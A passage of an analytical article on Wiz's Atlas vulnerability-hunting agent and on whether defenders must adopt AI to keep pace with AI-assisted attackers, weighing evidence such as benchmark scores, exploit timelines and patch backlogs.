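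3. **Argue for and against.** One agent argues that a suspected bug is exploitable and another that it isn't, perhaps because an earlier check rejects large widths. A third weighs the evidence and decides. Atlas then merges duplicate reports.
4. **Prove by running.** Atlas builds the program in a separate environment, gives it an image with a false width and observes whether the memory error occurs.

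Wiz credits the third stage with doing the most to keep false positives down, but a hypothetical example shows why Atlas still needs the fourth. Suppose the hunt produces 1,000 suspected bugs, of which 50 are real. If the argument stage keeps 90% of the real bugs and wrongly keeps 10% of the others, 45 real bugs and 95 false ones remain, so about two-thirds of the list is still wrong. Running the code can remove most of those false positives, and the argument stage has reduced the number of tests Atlas has to build from 1,000 to 140. The five real bugs rejected in the argument stage are lost unless another scan finds them.

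Wiz uses ordinary software, rather than a model, to move the work from stage to stage, and picks whichever model tests best at each task. It found current models very good at narrow tasks but "far less reliable and consistent" when they had to manage an open-ended job from start to finish. In testing, changes that seemed sensible to experienced researchers often made no difference or made the results worse.

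Atlas scored 90.9% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for AI vulnerability research, the highest score when Wiz published the result. For each task, CyberGym supplies the relevant code and a description of a known vulnerability, then checks whether the system can trigger it. This mostly tests the final stage of Atlas. Wiz acknowledges that reproducing a known bug is arguably easier than discovering a new one, so the score doesn't mean Atlas would find 90% of the bugs in unfamiliar code.

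Wiz says Atlas found more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, which is better evidence of discovery. The projects it scanned include the Linux kernel and Kubernetes, which people have examined for years. Atlas confirmed each finding by running it, so the total is more convincing than a count of unconfirmed findings would be. Wiz is withholding the technical details until the maintainers have fixes. It also did not break the findings down by severity or say what the scans cost, so it is hard to judge how much safer the work made these projects or whether a smaller company could afford it.

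An early version of Atlas also helped a Wiz researcher find a critical flaw in GitHub, for which GitHub paid the largest bounty in its history, according to Wiz. Because a skilled person was using the tool, this is weaker evidence of what Atlas can do alone.

Cost affects how Wiz plans to offer Atlas to customers, because deep scans are expensive and their results go out of date as developers change the code. Wiz Code, the company's product for securing software during development, would check every change and send the parts that look risky to Atlas or to Google's CodeMender, an AI tool that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. If Wiz Code wrongly treats a change as harmless, Atlas may never examine it.

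Atlas does not appear to have reached customers by late November 2026. In July Wiz was still "working to incorporate" it into Wiz Code. The mid-November homepage offered Red, Blue and Green, and the late-November list of posts included the technical account of Atlas but no announcement of a customer release. Google's CodeMender was still in preview on 5 November, according to *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google had just added human checks on the tool's local file changes and commands. It also let customers scan only the files changed since the last scan, which reduces the cost.

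Wiz released another agent that month to look for hidden AI risks inside companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026), dated 18 November. Wiz had been working on a related problem since at least April, when it introduced an automatic inventory of the AI models, software frameworks and coding assistants in a customer's systems, including those that staff had adopted without a security review.

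## 2026: must defenders adopt AI to keep pace?

Luttwak made his fullest case for AI in defense in the June 2026 interview in which he explained the sale to Google. The interviewer, Assaf Gilead, reminded him that he had talked about "dangerous" models two months earlier, and asked whether the prophecy had come true. Luttwak admitted that he himself hadn't understood how quickly AI would affect security. His argument, as Globes published it, has four steps:

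1. AI models are now better than the best humans at finding vulnerabilities.
2. Attackers can take a vulnerability and work out how to use it within hours.
3. Organizations are used to having about a month to fix a critical vulnerability.
4. They must therefore change the way they work and respond within hours.

This argument for speed supports adopting AI only if organizations can't respond within hours without it. Luttwak didn't try to show that in the interview, and it is only partly true. A company can set ordinary software to install updates on the night they come out. AI helps more when somebody first has to work out whether the company runs the affected program, which copies an outsider can reach, who maintains them and what a fix would break.

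### Are models better than the best humans?

The first premise has the best support. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported that Anthropic considered the model too powerful for public release and gave it to 40 organizations. According to Wiz's *Claude Mythos*, published under the company's name and not Luttwak's, Mythos can also use a published vulnerability and the code change that fixed it to produce a working exploit within hours.

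Wiz has since published evidence of its own. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari et al., 2026) describes flaws that AI discovered in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws let an outsider run programs on a server without logging in. They had existed for decades, but proving that anyone could exploit them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve." That is slightly weaker than Luttwak's premise, because work at the edge of human ability is still possible for humans. Four Wiz researchers wrote the paper, so skilled people presumably contributed to the work too.

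Finding a flaw in a program is also easier than getting through a whole company's defenses. According to Wiz's *Claude Mythos AI*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirmed that Mythos can break into weakly protected systems but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Developers have released stronger models since that test, so it doesn't show the limit of what AI can do now. But it is a reason not to use a model's skill at finding flaws to predict how many companies attackers will break into.

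### Hours, days and 22 seconds

Luttwak said that "statistics" show attackers using vulnerabilities within hours, but he didn't say which statistics. Wiz cited Cloud Security Alliance figures that put the average time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation at five days, with nearly a third of exploits appearing on day zero. If the average counts those exploits as taking zero days, the rest took about seven and a half days on average.

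Luttwak is right that taking a month to patch is too slow, because most of these attacks come sooner. But in these figures, "within hours" describes the fastest attacks better than the typical one. A company that patches in two days would be in time for many of the slower attacks. For attacks on day zero, even an hour may be too long, because there may be no patch to install when the attack begins.

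Attackers who break into a system now pass their access to whoever carries out the next stage in 22 seconds, according to M-Trends 2026, the annual report of Google's incident-response business, Mandiant. deSouza (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that this step used to take eight hours and presented the figure as a sign of what AI agents can do. A simple script can do it in seconds without any AI. The figure is a good reason to automate containment, because staff have very little time once an intruder is inside, but it has no bearing on how soon attackers will exploit a newly published flaw.

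Some of the best recent evidence on attackers' speed comes from break-ins at companies that provide tools for building with AI. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such companies that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Three reported signs of a swarm of attacking agents. Wiz traced two stolen keys belonging to the platforms' business customers and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes of the theft.

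For the next four days, one of the keys carried very little traffic, apparently to check that it still worked. Then the thieves used it to make about 800,000 requests to AI models in thirty hours, until somebody dealt with the key. The victim would have needed to act within half an hour to prevent the first test, but had four days to prevent nearly all of the misuse. A customer could use that time only if it knew about the theft, so prompt warnings from the platforms mattered at least as much as fast tools.

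These attacks are weak evidence for Luttwak's second premise. Three of the nine companies traced their incidents to stolen credentials, which let attackers in without needing to exploit a software flaw.

### Responding before the patch is ready

Most of the month in Luttwak's third premise goes to testing. An update can break the system it is meant to protect, so large organizations test it first. They had time to do so because the gap between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation was often months, according to the notes for *Security in the Age of Instant Exploits* (2026), a Software Engineering Daily podcast episode with Alon Schindel, Wiz's head of AI and threat research.

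Gal Nagli, who leads the team behind Wiz's Red Agent, said in Calcalist's *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter* that companies need to identify and respond to vulnerabilities within an hour, a tighter deadline than Luttwak's. Yet Wiz wrote in its April post on Mythos, "We will never be able to patch fast enough." In Wiz's view, a company that relies on patching before attackers strike will eventually lose.

These statements are consistent if responding means something other than patching. Suppose a flaw in an image-processing library becomes public at 9:00, and an online shop uses that library for customers' photo reviews. By 10:00 the shop could switch off photo uploads and keep selling while its engineers spend two days testing the patch. The shop would have to know where it uses the library and that it can do without uploads for two days. Somebody would also need permission to switch them off, which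 is why Wiz recommends approving such measures in advance.

Wiz also tells companies to design their systems assuming an attacker will run programs on some machine, and to isolate the critical machines. If a photo server can't reach the payment records, a break-in on that server does limited harm even when the response takes ten hours instead of one.

Much of this is ordinary engineering. Zach Lewis, who heads IT and security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez similar advice, which was to patch known vulnerabilities and strictly limit what each employee's account can do. AI can speed up the search for affected servers and excessive permissions, but a company that lacks these protections won't get them just by buying an agent.

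### Who knows more about the target

Luttwak said in June that "every capability will be for both defense and offense." If so, adopting AI might only keep defenders level with attackers. He still expects systems to end up more secure, but warned that organizations that respond too slowly are in trouble.

His colleagues give a fuller reason for optimism, which is that defenders have more context than attackers. Yinon Costica, another Wiz co-founder, said at a Google conference in April that the same model produces very different results depending on what it is given, and that defenders can give it much more information about their own systems. If they also move first and use the AI against their own systems, "we actually stand a chance to win," he said, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Wiz founder*. Raaz Herzberg, Wiz's marketing chief, similarly told Calcalist that organizations will always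 have far more information about their environments than outsiders.

A company about to publish a staff portal, for example, can use an AI model to check the source code and the server's permissions, and may find that the server can open the payroll database. An attacker using AI would see only the login page. The company can also run these checks the day before the portal goes online, when no attacker can reach it.

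The advantage is greatest for software that only one company runs. Once the company fixes its portal, the flaw is gone everywhere. With shared software such as PHP, the maker's patch also shows attackers which lines of code changed, and they can work backwards from there to the flaw. Wiz expects them to use AI to do this. Every customer who hasn't installed the patch then has to do so before attackers exploit the flaw, even though a defender found it first. Context helps customers find the affected machines faster, but it doesn't give them a head start over attackers.

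Costica said that attackers "hopefully" know much less, but an intruder who gets into the ticket system or the code repository can also feed what they find there into a model. A complete map of a company's weaknesses would be even more useful to them, so a defender who builds one has to protect it.

Defenders also need their context in a form that a model can use. In *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, Bruce Schneier (2025) quoted Miessler, a fellow security writer, as concluding that "context wins." But Miessler thought language models were nowhere near ready to handle an entire company's context. Wiz partly addresses this by keeping the context in the Security Graph and letting the model fetch what it needs.

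There are few customer results that would settle the question. deSouza cited one from the bank Morgan Stanley, which he said had cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A drop to 90 seconds is about 97%, and a 99.9% cut would leave less than three seconds. He also called the 90 seconds "proactive mitigation," which involves more work than detection. Either version would be a large improvement, but Google sells the product and didn't explain how the times were measured.

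### More findings than repairs

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, which sells application security software, doubts that getting better at finding vulnerabilities changes much. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez. He pointed out that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos found had no patch when Anthropic announced the model.

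That figure was bound to be high in April because most of the discoveries were new. But Wiz also expects AI to find a large number of flaws in critical software, which would leave security teams with many more patches to install.

Faster discovery can make a backlog grow much faster. Suppose a team receives 100 serious findings a week and fixes 90, so its backlog grows by ten. If AI doubles the number of findings and the team still fixes 90, the backlog grows by 110 a week. The extra flaws existed before anyone found them, and it is better to know about them. But the team now has to choose which 90 of 200 to fix, and a poor choice leaves a dangerous flaw unfixed.

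Nagli told Calcalist that people ask an AI model for 100 vulnerabilities and submit them to collect rewards. Many of these vulnerabilities don't exist, and companies spend days sorting them out, which leaves less time for repairs.

However, not every real vulnerability needs an emergency response. If a company could tell in advance which ones attackers will use against it, it could respond to those within hours and leave the rest to its normal schedule. Wiz's ranking by attack path and the verdicts of its Green Agent are attempts to predict this. The repair bottleneck therefore weakens the case for buying more tools to find vulnerabilities, but strengthens the case for AI that triages well or writes fixes that developers can trust.

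It is less certain that AI can write such fixes reliably. In April 2026 Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, doubted that AI would patch vulnerabilities as easily as it finds them, because patching often requires broader testing and understanding. He thought AI could close the gap if it also tested patches in a copy of the customer's system. Otherwise attackers can exploit a vulnerability until each customer installs the fix.

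### Who gains first

Wiz's executives say that defenders may already be gaining the upper hand. Miessler forecast that attackers would have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced security teams. Schneier agreed in a post of October 2025. Counted from that post, the three to five years would end between late 2028 and late 2030.

Defenders did get a head start with Mythos, because Anthropic chose who could use it. Wiz estimated that similar abilities would reach models that anyone can run without restrictions in 12 to 18 months, or about April to October 2027. If Wiz's and Miessler's forecasts are both right, attackers will have at least a year with such models before the average defender catches up. But Miessler's forecast is older than Mythos, and AI has since improved quickly for both sides. The two forecasts also suggest that companies will gain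 the advantage at different times. A bank with a complete inventory and a large security team might have it now, while a small hospital might wait a decade.

Schneier's April essay instead distinguishes new software from old. He expects new software to favor defenders, because AI can find and fix flaws while developers are still writing it. Old software is more vulnerable, particularly in industrial equipment and connected devices that have no security team to update them and sometimes can't be updated at all. For example, PHP released a patch for the flaws on 21 October, the day Wiz published its findings, but every version from the past decade had at least one of them, and owners of forgotten websites may never install the patch.

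Luttwak's long-term hopes seem to go further. Nagli told Calcalist that "Ami often says" we are moving toward a world that may eventually have no vulnerabilities. This is a colleague's paraphrase, and in the June interview Luttwak himself predicted only that systems would be more secure. Schneier calls code with no vulnerabilities an impossible goal, though he thinks very good AI could bring software close to it. Even then, attackers would turn to stealing credentials or tricking employees. The October thieves were already using stolen keys, which would have worked even if the victims' companies had perfect code.

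### When the model is wrong or switched off

Luttwak told Globes that organizations have to alter the entire way they work, and that the change is "not just 'let's use AI.'" If an agent writes a repair in three minutes but the company approves changes only on Thursdays, a flaw found on Friday stays open for six days. To close it sooner, managers have to decide who may approve what, and how many broken services they will accept in return.

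People also have to check the agents. "AI still hallucinates sometimes," Nagli told Calcalist, and he said the work still needs deep expertise. Those checks are hard to fit into his one-hour deadline. An expert who needs 20 minutes to check a finding can check three in that hour, and the agent may have produced thirty overnight. Red and Atlas reduce the problem by proving that an attack works, but that doesn't prove the proposed repair is safe.

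Defenders who rely on AI also depend on the companies and governments that control it. Lukash (2026), in *“Can Hack Anything That Moves”*, a Hebrew-language report for the news site ynet, reported that Anthropic had to disable two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, within days of their launch, after the US government ordered limits on their use. When Gilead raised the ban a few days later, Luttwak replied that models, like the cloud, are "critical infrastructure," and become more so as reliance on them grows. He thought few products strategically depended on AI so far, and advised planning for resilience. Asked whether Israel should develop its own large language model, he said he had no clear answer.

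For a security team, resilience could mean having a second model ready, or analysts who still practice investigating by hand. Attackers may not need either if they run models on their own machines. Schneier noted that AI companies' efforts to stop misuse matter less as more people run powerful models this way. A shutdown could therefore leave a defender without AI while an attacker's tools keep running.
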